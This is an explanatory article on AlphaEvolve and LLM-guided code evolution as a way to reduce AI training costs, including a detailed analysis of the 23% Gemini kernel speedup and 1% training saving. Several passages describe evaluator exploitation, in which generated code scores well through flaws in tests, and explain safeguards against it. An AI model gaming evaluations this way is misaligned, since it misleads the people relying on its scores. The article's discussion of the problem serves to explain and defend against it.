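# Code evolution guided by language models as a way to cut AI training costs

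## Where training time goes and how code evolution searches for savings

Code evolution improves computer programs by automatic search. The search keeps a pool of programs, has a language model rewrite some of them, scores the results by running them, and keeps the good ones. A language model is an AI system that generates text, including code; ChatGPT runs on one. Since 2025, several AI companies have used this method on the software that trains and runs their own models. In the best-known case, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made one small program in the training code of Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

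AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models. An AI system that makes its successor cheaper to train is a small example of AI improving AI, and if such gains were large enough and built on one another, they would speed up AI progress generally. Their size depends on practical details, starting with which operations take up the chips' time.

### What a training run spends its time on

To train a language model, a company feeds it text in batches, measures how badly it predicts that text, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine its output) to reduce the error. Each round is called a training step. A run repeats nearly the same step many times, so a small saving per step adds up.

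Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. The model's parameters are stored in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and the model processes text by multiplying other matrices by them. Attention, which relates each word of a passage to the others, also consists largely of matrix products, and the computation it requires grows steeply as passages get longer. Companies do this work on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning, mainly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

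Moving numbers to the arithmetic units also takes time. An accelerator has a large main memory and a much smaller one right beside the arithmetic units. On a TPU, the small memory delivers data around 22 times as fast as the large one, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*. Large models do not fit on a single chip, so engineers spread them over many, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results over links that are even slower than main memory. On the TPU v5p, each link axis carries data at about a twenty-fifth of the main memory's rate.

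Then there is plain idleness. A common way to spread a model over chips is to give each group of chips a few of its layers and pass small slices of the batch, called microbatches, down the line as in a factory. The last group has nothing to do until the first slice arrives, and the first group has nothing to do while the last slices finish. *RPEG* (2026) gives the idle share under a widely used schedule as

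(P − 1) / (m + P − 1),

where P is the number of stages and m the number of microbatches. Four stages and eight microbatches leave the chips idle 27% of the time. With 32 microbatches the figure drops to 9%. The order of work matters as well. When *A Flexible Programmable Pipeline Parallelism Framework for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) compared several schedules on the same models, computation time hardly moved, since every schedule has to compute the whole model, but waiting time differed noticeably.

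No single breakdown holds for all training runs. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026) found that computation dominated the language workloads it measured, while updating the parameters and synchronizing them across chips took roughly 3% to 11% of the time. Two small image models in the same tests spent up to 20% of their time waiting for data to load. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) treats the synchronization between copies of a large GPT-style model as negligible. These are research measurements, and their percentages can't be assumed to hold at frontier scale, meaning the scale of the leading companies' largest runs at a given time.

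In the *LM-SimBench* (2026) breakdown of a training step for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a few matrix shapes account for most of the time spent on matrix operations. An engineer can therefore speed up a good part of the computation by making operations on those shapes faster.

### Kernels, and why the same product can be fast or slow

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. It sets the order of the work and how data moves, so two kernels can compute the same product at very different speeds.

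A chip's multiplication unit accepts only small matrices, so to multiply larger ones, the kernel cuts both inputs into blocks, which is called tiling. The output block in row i and column j is the sum, over k, of block (i, k) of the first matrix times block (k, j) of the second. Any block size gives the same answer up to rounding, but the chip must copy each block from the large memory to the small one before using it, and with small blocks it copies the same numbers many times.

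How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for 16-bit numbers, a kernel that produces output blocks of height *a* and width *b* performs about *ab*/(*a* + *b*) operations for each byte it loads. This gives 64 operations per byte for blocks of 128 by 128 and 341 for blocks of 512 by 1,024. A TPU v5e can do about 240 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so it spends most of its time waiting for data with the smaller blocks but does not have to wait with the larger ones.

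The measured difference is even larger. JAX's *Matrix Multiplication*, a guide from the software library on which Google builds Gemini, times both block sizes on a TPU v5e. Multiplying two matrices 8,192 numbers wide took 91.8 milliseconds with blocks of 128, or 6.1% of the chip's peak speed. With the larger blocks it took 6.1 milliseconds, or 91.5% of peak, which is fifteen times faster. Memory traffic alone cannot explain the gap, since 64 operations per byte, against the 240 needed for peak speed, would still allow about 27% of peak. The rest is probably the overhead of running 262,144 small block products instead of 1,024 bigger ones.

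Block size is limited because the blocks have to fit into the chip's small memory. When a matrix yields only a few blocks, the chip also spends a larger share of its time starting up and winding down, when it cannot load one block while multiplying another. Even the larger blocks reached only 8.6% of peak on matrices 1,024 wide. Engineers can test many block sizes for every matrix shape, or they can write a tiling heuristic, a rule for cutting a large matrix multiplication into blocks that suit the chip's memory. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for such a rule in the Gemini case. The same problem arises on GPUs, which divide the output matrix into tiles and assign each tile to a group of threads, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User Guide*.

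Kernel writers can change more than block size. JAX's *Writing high-performance matrix multiplication kernels for Blackwell* starts from a basic kernel that uses 37.6% of a recent Nvidia chip's capacity and reaches 69.4% after six rewrites, most of which concern what fetches data and when. Nvidia's library, cuBLAS, reached 63.4% on the same matrix multiplication. So even code that specialists have tuned for years can be improved on.

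### How a local speedup becomes an overall saving

A faster kernel shortens the run only in proportion to the time the run spends in that kernel:

overall saving = share of total time × fraction of that part's time saved.

If an operation takes up 20% of a training run, making it twice as fast would shorten the run by 20% × 50% = 10%. A 100-day run would then take 90 days. Speeding up this operation could never save more than 20% of the original time, even if the operation became instantaneous.

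"Speedup" here means the old running time divided by the new running time, minus one. Code that runs twice as fast has a speedup of 100% and saves 50% of the time. A speedup of 25% saves 20% of the time, because the new running time is 1/1.25 of the old one. In general, a speedup of *s* saves a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the time, and the formula uses this fraction rather than *s*.

A chip can often compute and communicate at the same time. *DES-LOC* (2025) models total training time as computation time plus communication time. *How To Scale Your Model* treats that sum as the upper limit and the longer of the two times as the lower limit, and advises engineers to plan around the lower limit because good code comes close to it. When the two activities overlap well, speeding up the shorter one saves almost no time.

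*MTraining* (2025) gives a clear example, from attention over very long texts on 32 GPUs. Before the paper's proposed improvement, the operation ran in 32 steps and took 34.1 milliseconds. Each step needed 0.51 milliseconds of arithmetic, while the data for the next step took 0.98 milliseconds to arrive from another machine. A kernel that halved the arithmetic would remove about 8 milliseconds of work, but the operation would finish only about a quarter of a millisecond sooner, because every step except the last would still take as long as the data transfer. The "share of total time" in the formula therefore has to mean the time during which the rest of the run is waiting for that part.

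### Hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency

Everything so far concerns hardware efficiency, meaning how much useful computation a given set of chips delivers per hour. The larger blocks in the JAX test, for example, don't change the mathematics, so a model trained with them learns the same things in less time.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Improving it means changing the mathematics of training. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the format of AlphaEvolve's edits with a small image-recognition program. The language model proposes replacing the program's optimizer, the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments of the parameters. The edit swaps Adam, a standard choice, for AdamW, which also pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at each step. If a change like this let the program reach the same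 accuracy in fewer steps, training would cost less even on chips that ran no faster.

A model design that does better on benchmarks may run less efficiently on the chips a company owns. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* warns that a 20% gain on benchmarks is worth nothing if the model uses the chip 20% less efficiently. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whose attention works with blocks of numbers 64 wide. That width is normal for models designed for GPUs, but recent TPUs run best on multiples of 256, so the model uses them poorly.

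Faster kernels and better training methods also differ in how hard they are to test. An engineer can check a new kernel by running it, timing it, and comparing its output with the old kernel's, but checking a new training method requires training a model with it. A full-scale run for every idea would be too expensive, so an automatic search for better methods has to rely on a proxy task, a small experiment that stands in for the full run. A gain on the proxy task may not hold at full scale.

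### The evolutionary loop

Kernel engineers already work in a loop. MaxText's *Optimizing with Pallas kernels*, a guide for people who train models on Google's software, sums it up as code, profile, tune, repeat. Code evolution automates that loop. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that the search may change, and writes the evaluator, the automatic test that runs a candidate program and returns its scores. The search then repeats five steps, which Novikov and colleagues set out in a few lines of pseudocode:

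1. **Choose a parent.** The search draws one program from the program database, the store of all scored programs, usually with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. **Prompt the model.** It assembles a text containing these programs, their scores and a description of the task, and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. **Apply the edit.** The model replies with a change to the code, and the search applies it to the parent to get a child program.
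4. **Run the evaluator.** The child program runs and receives its scores.
5. **Store the result.** The child goes into the database, where it can become a parent in turn.

The vocabulary comes from evolutionary algorithms, which are much older methods that imitate mutation and selection. Programmers had to write the mutation rules for these algorithms by hand, and Novikov and colleagues point out that such rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, and its edits are more like a programmer's deliberate changes. As in the older methods, better programs become parents more often, but a well-designed database also keeps some variety because the current best program may not lead to further improvements.

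The fourth step has to be automatic because a search may go through thousands of candidates, far more than any engineer could review. Language models also readily produce code that looks right but fails, so the code has to be run to separate good edits from bad ones. Novikov and colleagues accept that the method therefore can't handle problems that require experiments by hand.

The search also relies entirely on the score. If a test timed a kernel without checking its output, a program that did no work would get the top score. This is evaluator exploitation, in which a candidate scores well through a flaw in the test rather than by doing the task better. Accurate timings can also mislead, because the same kernel runs at different speeds on different numbers. JAX's Blackwell guide therefore advises readers to disbelieve any matrix-multiplication benchmark that does not specify its input data.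 An evaluator that times candidates on unrepresentative matrices may pick a kernel that is no faster in the training run.

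## How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 and published a technical paper the same week. Most of the design of its evolutionary loop deals with what to show the language model before each edit and how to test thousands of edits without wasting computer time.

### What the user supplies

AlphaEvolve can rewrite only the stretches of code that the user marks with a comment line before and after each one. The starting code has to run, but it doesn't have to be good. According to Novikov and colleagues, it can consist of one-line functions that return a constant.

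A tutorial from Google, *Get started with AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, begins with a crude program that arranges 26 circles in simple rings inside a square. The goal is to maximize the sum of their radii. The code that computes positions and radii lies between the markers, and the code that checks for overlaps lies outside them, so a candidate can't cheat in the most direct way, by rewriting its own test. It can still exploit gaps in the test. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, gives the example of fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss.

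The evaluator is a function called `evaluate`, which can return several scores. AlphaEvolve tries to maximize each one. To minimize a quantity, the user has `evaluate` return its negative, as the tutorial does with the length of a travelling salesman's route. For a mathematical problem, `evaluate` can be very simple. If the user wants the largest possible graph with a certain property, the function runs the candidate to get a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. In more demanding cases, it trains a machine-learning model and measures its performance.

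Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often helps even when the user cares about only one. They guess that this happens because programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, and including a mix of them in the prompt may lead the model to make more varied proposals.

The user also has to decide what to evolve. To find a dense packing of circles, for example, they can evolve the list of positions, a function that constructs the packing, or a program that searches for one within a fixed time. Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructing functions suit highly symmetric solutions and that search programs suit irregular ones. For many of their mathematical problems they chose search programs. Each candidate program received the best construction so far and a time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. The final constructions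 often came from a sequence of these programs, in which early ones made large gains from a random start and later ones made small refinements.

### The prompt

A component called the prompt sampler assembles the language model's prompt. The prompt contains the programs and their scores, along with instructions on how to propose a change. The user can add background material such as equations, code snippets or whole research papers.

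Two optional features make the prompts more varied. The user can write alternative wordings for parts of the prompt, and the sampler picks among them at random with set probabilities. AlphaEvolve can also have the language model write instructions and context for its own later prompts. It keeps these texts in a separate database and evolves them alongside the programs.

Prompts can also include information about failures. In Google's circle exercise, a candidate whose circles overlap gets a score of minus infinity, and the evaluator attaches a note identifying the rule it broke. The model receives this note so that it can avoid the mistake in the next candidates.

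### The edits and the models that write them

The model replies with one or more search-and-replace blocks, each of which quotes a piece of the current code exactly and gives its replacement. For very short programs, or when a complete rewrite makes more sense, the user can have the model output the whole marked section instead.

The University of Virginia's *Module*, a course page on coding agents, points out that the model writes each edit from a single prompt and can't first run the code, profile it to see where the time goes or look up documentation. The page considers this the bottleneck in work such as improving a well-tuned GPU kernel by the last few percent. A coding agent, meaning a language model that plans, edits files, runs tools and reads the results over many steps, can do all of these things before it settles on a change. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a coding agent,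 but they mean the whole pipeline, in which the feedback arrives through later prompts.

The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro. Flash responds quickly, so it can supply many candidates, while Pro is more capable and occasionally contributes a better idea. AlphaEvolve runs many prompts and tests in parallel. Its developers tuned it to try as many ideas as possible within a given computing budget, even if any single idea takes longer.

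### An example: editing an image classifier

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the edits with a small program that trains a neural network to sort images into ten classes. The user has put markers around the definition of the network and around the training settings to try. The `evaluate` function is outside the markers and returns the network's accuracy, a second score based on the probabilities it assigns, and the average of the two.

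The prompt begins with an instruction to act as an expert software developer, followed by two programs. The earlier program has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and reaches an accuracy of 79.6% and an average score of 0.513. The current program has one convolutional layer followed by three residual blocks. These are groups of layers that add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train. This program reaches an accuracy of 86.2% and an average score of 0.624. The prompt ends with a request for a new idea to improve the code.

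The model's reply starts with the reasons for its changes. A network with three residual blocks is simple, so adding more should let it learn more complex features, and some regularization should keep it from fitting the training images too closely. The reply then contains two edits, one that replaces the three residual blocks with six and one that switches from Adam to AdamW.

This example illustrates the format, and Novikov and colleagues don't report the edited program's score. But it shows why the choice of scores matters for cheaper training. Six blocks need more computation than three. If `evaluate` returns only measures of accuracy, nothing in the search discourages larger and slower networks, so the user has to include the computing cost in the score or give every candidate the same computing budget.

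The paper also shows the edits from a search with a reported result. The search started from a standard program that looks for ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW again, changed the program's starting values, added random noise at several points, rewrote the error that the program tries to minimize and introduced new settings to try. The resulting program multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The loop built one change on top of another in this search, which a single reply to a single prompt did not have to do in the classifier example.

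### Testing candidates without wasting time

Most proposed programs are not improvements, so fully testing each one would be wasteful. AlphaEvolve lets the user arrange the tests in stages of increasing difficulty. A new program first runs on a small scale, which catches faulty code, and advances to each later stage only if it did well enough in the earlier ones.

Testing candidates in stages can save a lot of time. If a quick check takes one minute, the full test takes ten hours, and one candidate in twenty passes the check, testing 1,000 candidates takes about 517 hours instead of 10,000. However, the early stages may reject a program that would have done well in the later ones. That is unlikely to matter much for code that crashes, but it could matter for a training method whose advantage appears only in longer runs.

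AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as whether a program is simple. The user can add the grade to the other scores or use it to discard candidates.

Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend on the order of 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. On one machine, that would take more than four days. A search that needed 15 successive edits, as the matrix search did, would take at least two months, because each edit has to wait for the results of the one before. If the user can split the test over 100 machines, each evaluation takes about an hour. A hundred compute-hours is more than enough to time a kernel and enough to train a small model, but far too little for a training run at frontier scale, so a search for better training methods still has to use proxy tasks.

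### The program database

AlphaEvolve has to favour good programs in later prompts while keeping the programs varied. Novikov and colleagues say their solution was inspired by two older methods, MAP-Elites and island-based populations.

MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits other than their score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples. The method divides each trait into ranges, so two traits form a grid. Each cell keeps the best program found so far with that combination of ranges, and a new program competes only with the one already in its cell.

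Suppose the best program has 200 lines and scores 0.90, and a new program with 30 lines scores 0.80. In a simple ranking, the short program would soon fall behind dozens of variants of the long one and disappear. In the grid, it stays until another program of similar length and complexity beats it. A later prompt can include both programs, and the model may use the short one's idea in the long one.

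Island methods split the pool of programs into groups, called islands, that evolve separately. Each island draws parents from its own members, so a program that scores well early can dominate its own island without displacing programs on the others. The method occasionally copies good programs from one island to another so that useful discoveries can spread.

MAP-Elites preserves variety by keeping programs with different traits, while islands do so by keeping lines of descent separate, even when their programs have similar lengths. Novikov and colleagues' description of the database doesn't specify which traits AlphaEvolve uses, how many islands it has or how often programs move between them, so other developers have had to make their own choices. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on using AlphaEvolve in mathematics, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and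 DeepEvolve among the open-source systems that followed.

### FunSearch, the predecessor

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 as a method for mathematical discovery. FunSearch already combined a language model, an automatic evaluator and a pool of programs, but it worked on a much smaller scale. Novikov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FunSearch, compare the two:

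| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | An entire file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Model outputs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Test of one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Leading models; stronger ones help |
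| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background material and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve may use similar total amounts of testing time. For FunSearch, a million candidates at 20 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours on a CPU, the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. For AlphaEvolve, 3,000 candidates at 100 compute-hours each would take 300,000 hours. Both figures are upper limits, and an hour on an accelerator costs far more than an hour on a CPU. FunSearch tested a huge number of small edits briefly, whereas AlphaEvolve can test each candidate for longer because it needs far fewer of them.

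For cutting AI training costs, AlphaEvolve's most important change from FunSearch is probably that it allows longer tests on accelerators. Running a TPU kernel on a CPU doesn't show how fast it is on a TPU. When Novikov and colleagues later ran a search on Gemini's training code, they had to time every candidate on real TPUs, which FunSearch's limits ruled out.

### No evaluator, no search

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, which excludes much of natural science. AlphaEvolve can use a language model's opinion of an idea as a score, but its developers haven't optimized it for that.

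Software for training AI is a better fit, but someone still has to write a good evaluator, which can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts spent many months refining their problem set-ups. Many details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw the first results, and they had to discover which constraints and scores would steer the search towards valid solutions. A fair comparison between AlphaEvolve and human engineers has to count this work as well as the search's running time.

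### From research system to cloud service

Google first used AlphaEvolve internally. On 9 December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview, which Google Cloud customers could apply to join through an early-access program. In a review of the first year, published in May 2026, Novikov and colleagues wrote that Google now used the system regularly in designing its next TPUs. AlphaEvolve became generally available on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

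In the cloud version, Google provides the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, and the customer has to design and build the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. The customer's software requests candidates from Google, tests them on whatever machines the customer chooses and sends back the scores. This lets customers test code on the hardware that will run it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, tested kernels on the AMD GPUs of its Frontier supercomputer.

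The number of candidates in a search varies widely. Google's circle exercise stops after ten. The payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 in three weeks, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, or about twelve an hour.

Some of the tools around the service can do less than the 2025 paper describes. Google offers add-ons that let a coding assistant set up and run a search for the user, but Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* warns that they handle only Python and that Google hasn't yet validated them on several marked blocks at once. The service itself can also evolve programs in Rust and C++, for which Google offers a tutorial. Another Google example searches for better settings for fine-tuning Gemma, Google's family of open language models, and trains the candidates on GPUs. Customers can therefore use AlphaEvolve on language model training, at least on a small scale.

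Google has changed the underlying models several times. The circle exercise uses Gemini 3.5 Flash with a weight of 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a weight of 30%. On 29 September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash became the default for customers who don't choose a model, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon became available as an option on 13 October, and on 22 October Google Cloud announced that it would become the default for new experiments on 26 October. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Google's notices, lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen as another option from 16 November.

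Customers can still combine a fast model with a stronger one, as the 2025 version did, but they must now choose the mix themselves. In Novikov and colleagues' tests on the matrix-multiplication problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it had only a small model. The results in their 2025 paper may therefore understate what the same method can find with current models.

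## The Gemini training kernel: a 23% speedup and a 1% saving

Google's engineers write some of Gemini's kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX that gives programmers detailed control over accelerators. One of these kernels multiplies large matrices using a tiling heuristic that experts had designed. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a better heuristic. They report that the new one made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%, and that Google has deployed it in production.

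### Why engineers want a heuristic

For a matrix product AB = C, a tiling heuristic sets three block dimensions, M, N and P. Blocks of A are M by N, blocks of B are N by P, and blocks of C are M by P. One block of each matrix has to fit in the chip's small memory at the same time.

It is hard to tell which block sizes will fit. If M is 512 and both N and P are 1,024, with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit running totals, the three blocks take up about 5 megabytes. Loading the next pair of input blocks at the same time takes another 3. Other operations in the training step may need some of the same memory. So do the extra operations that engineers build into a kernel, such as applying a function to each block of C before it goes back to main memory. Novikov and colleagues say that choosing good block sizes requires knowing all of this, as well as the shapes that suit the chip's multiplication unit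 and the quirks of the compiler, which translates the kernel into instructions for the chip.

Instead of using a heuristic, engineers can time many block sizes for each matrix shape, which is called autotuning. With eight possible values for each of M, N and P, there are 512 combinations per shape. Testing them all for 100 shapes, at five seconds per test, would keep one chip busy for about three days. A good autotuner tests far fewer combinations, but it has to run again whenever a shape changes, such as when a researcher makes a layer wider. Novikov and colleagues object that this interrupts research. A heuristic immediately gives block sizes for any shape, including shapes nobody has timed, though it may miss the best choice for a particular one.

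*Waypoint* (2026), a paper on choosing block sizes for CPUs, illustrates what such a heuristic can take into account. It uses OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, to evolve heuristics for the matrix products that a language model computes when someone uses it. The search starts from six programs, each on its own island. One chooses blocks mainly by the number format and the ratio of the matrix dimensions. Another limits them by the size of the chip's caches (its small, fast memories), and a third concentrates on dividing the work among threads. OpenEvolve can then mutate and combine these approaches.

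### How the search worked

Novikov and colleagues automatically collected realistic input shapes from users of the Gemini kernel and used half of these shapes in the search. AlphaEvolve proposed code for the heuristic that chooses block sizes, and the evaluator ran the kernel with those sizes on real TPUs. The goal was to minimize the running time.

They held back the other half of the shapes to test the final heuristic. A program could do very well in the search just by listing the best block sizes for the shapes used there. It would be useless on any other shape, and testing it on the held-out half would reveal this. However, both halves came from the same users, so the test is better evidence of how the heuristic performs for the models Google was training at the time than for a later Gemini with different layers or a new generation of TPUs.

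AlphaEvolve could change only the heuristic that chooses block sizes, not the code that does the multiplication, so Novikov and colleagues describe the kernel as correct by construction. A bad heuristic could slow the kernel, or stop it from running by choosing blocks that don't fit, but it couldn't make the kernel return a wrong product. AlphaEvolve therefore couldn't exploit the evaluator in the most obvious way, by leaving out some of the work to save time, so running time alone was a reasonably safe score.

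*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve found the heuristic purely from measured running times, without any details of the hardware. Novikov and colleagues don't claim this. They don't publish the search's prompt, which may have included background material on the chip. They also don't specify whether the search started from the experts' heuristic. If it did, the starting code already contained a good deal of knowledge about the chip.

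### From 23% to 1%

The two figures together imply how much of Gemini's training time the kernel took up. If 23% is a speedup in the usual sense, the kernel saves 0.23/1.23, or 18.7%, of its time. Dividing the overall saving by this fraction gives the kernel's share of training time:

share = 1% / 18.7% ≈ 5.3%.

"23% faster" can also mean that something takes 23% less time. In that case, the kernel's share of training time is 1% / 23%, or about 4.3%. Neither the technical paper nor the announcement defines the term.

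| | 23% is a speedup | 23% is the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel time saved | 18.7% | 23% |
| Kernel's share of training time before the change | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| The same share if the true saving is between 0.5% and 1.5% | 2.7% to 8.0% | 2.2% to 6.5% |
| Part of the original training time that the kernel still takes | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Even a kernel that took no time to run would have saved only 4% to 5% of Gemini's training time, or perhaps as much as 8% if Google rounded the 1% down from just under 1.5%. Each further speedup of the same size also saves less, because the kernel has less time left to cut. If the first saving was exactly 1%, another 23% speedup would save 0.8% of the original training time. To save much more than this, Google has to speed up other parts of the run.

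Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, but this one kernel accounts for only around 5% of training time. Most of Gemini's matrix products presumably run in other kernels or in code that the compiler generates.

The calculation assumes that the 23% is an average weighted by running time, but Novikov and colleagues don't say how they averaged. For example, a new heuristic might cut a kernel's time on one shape from 10 milliseconds to 5, a speedup of 100%, and leave its time on another at 100 milliseconds. The plain average of the two speedups is 50%, but the total time falls only from 110 milliseconds to 105, a saving of 4.5%. If the 23% is a plain average over shapes, the kernel's share of training time could be well above or below 5%.

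Novikov and colleagues describe a search on one kernel but give the 23% as an average "across all kernels", probably meaning the versions of that kernel for different input shapes. It is also unclear whether the average covers the shapes used in the search, the held-out shapes or both. Performance on the held-out shapes would be the better guide to ordinary use.

### What the saving is worth

Cutting training time by 1% saves $1 million on a $100 million run if the cost is proportional to the time. A 100-day run would finish a day earlier. Google could instead keep the budget the same and train for about 1% more steps. The saving recurs in every later run that uses the kernel on similar shapes.

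The search itself probably cost much less than that, though Novikov and colleagues give no figure. Suppose AlphaEvolve tested 3,000 heuristics, each on one TPU for ten minutes. That would take 500 TPU-hours and cost $2,500 at an assumed price of $5 an hour. The language model's output and the engineers' time would add to the total, and the engineers' time may well have been the largest expense.

A 1% saving is mainly valuable to companies that train very large models. A small company that spends $1 million on a training run would save $10,000, which would not pay a kernel engineer for very long.

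According to the headline of VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the system saved "millions" in computing costs. Google has not published a dollar figure. At a 1% saving, the kernel alone would save several million dollars only if the training it was used in cost several hundred million. Google may well spend that much, but the headline also covers AlphaEvolve's work on data centers, where a small percentage saving applies to a much larger bill.

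### How strong the evidence is

All of this comes from Google's own account. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) found the practical results impressive but said he could not evaluate them in depth, partly because he is not an expert in these areas and partly because Google had not given enough information. He also asked the developers to publish the amount of human time, the number of attempts and the amount of computing that went into both their successes and their failures.

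For the kernel, Novikov and colleagues don't name the version of Gemini or the generation of TPU. They don't report how many shapes they collected, how much the speedup varied between shapes, or whether the new heuristic was slower on some of them. They give no error bars for the 23% speedup or the 1% saving. They also don't print the heuristic, so nobody outside Google can check what AlphaEvolve changed.

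More importantly, Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the 1%, which they call the saving "corresponding" to the kernel's speedup. They may have timed Gemini's training with the old and the new heuristic, or they may have multiplied the kernel's share of the training time by the fraction saved. The second method would overstate the gain if part of the kernel's work overlaps with communication between chips. For a different AlphaEvolve result, on data-center scheduling, they state that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulation results, but they report no such confirmation for the kernel. Google could easily settle the matter by timing a few thousand training steps with each heuristic on the same chips.

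The 23% speedup is also measured only against the experts' heuristic. Without a comparison with autotuning, we can't tell how close either heuristic comes to the best block sizes. If the old heuristic was far from the best, engineers might have gained as much by tuning the most common shapes. The saving would still be real, but AlphaEvolve's part in it would be less impressive.

No outside group appears to have replicated the result, and none could do so exactly without Gemini's training code. *Waypoint* is the closest parallel. Its search scores each heuristic against the best block sizes from an exhaustive search, a kind of comparison that Google's account lacks. But it covers running trained models on CPUs, so it can't confirm a figure for training on TPUs.

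Still, there are good reasons to believe the gain is real, though the exact numbers are less certain. Block sizes can make an enormous difference to speed, as the fifteenfold gap in JAX's own test showed, so it is quite plausible that an expert's heuristic left room for a 23% speedup on some mix of shapes. The search timed the kernel on real chips and could not lower the time by skipping work. The claimed saving of 1% is also modest.

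### Months, weeks and days

Google also claims that AlphaEvolve saved its engineers time, but it has published two versions of this claim. In the technical paper, Novikov and colleagues write that the time needed to optimize the kernel fell from several months of dedicated engineering to days of automated experiments. In the announcement published the same week, they write that it fell from weeks of expert effort to days. The Decoder repeated the version with weeks in *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*.

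If "days" means three working days, AlphaEvolve would be five times as fast as engineers who take three weeks, and more than twenty times as fast as engineers who take three months. Both versions also compare people's working time with a machine's running time. Somebody had to collect the shapes, write the evaluator and check the winning heuristic. Google doesn't report how long that took, so we can't tell from either version how much engineering time the search saved.

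Even so, faster tuning may matter as much as the 1% saving itself. Novikov and colleagues wanted to speed up kernel design for new hardware, and a heuristic for one generation of TPUs may suit the next one badly. A heuristic also saves more time the earlier in a training run it is ready. If it cuts the remaining time by 1%, it shortens a 100-day run by 0.95 days when engineers have it on day 5, but by only 0.4 days when they have it on day 60.

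### The 48-multiplication method is a separate result

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, played no part in making Gemini cheaper to train.

The new heuristic can't have reduced the number of multiplications, because a tiled kernel still carries out every multiplication of the ordinary textbook method. The announcement is easy to misread on this point. In it, Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve found smarter ways to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller problems. Strassen's 1969 method and its successors also divide a large product into smaller ones, but they combine the blocks in a way that requires fewer multiplications.

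The two results came from separate searches with different goals. In the mathematical search, Novikov and colleagues scored each program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from random starting points, not by its running time on a TPU.

The 48-multiplication method is also unlikely to help much in training. An engineer could in principle divide two large matrices into 4×4 grids of blocks and multiply them with 48 block products, compared with 64 for the textbook method and 49 for Strassen's. The improvement on Strassen's method is about 2%, before counting the extra additions and data movement. Davis also points out that AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, as they normally do in language models. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he puts the true count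 for real matrices between 50 and 144. He thinks the method might help in very large, high-precision computations on complex matrices, but he expects such cases to be rare.

### Later figures from Google

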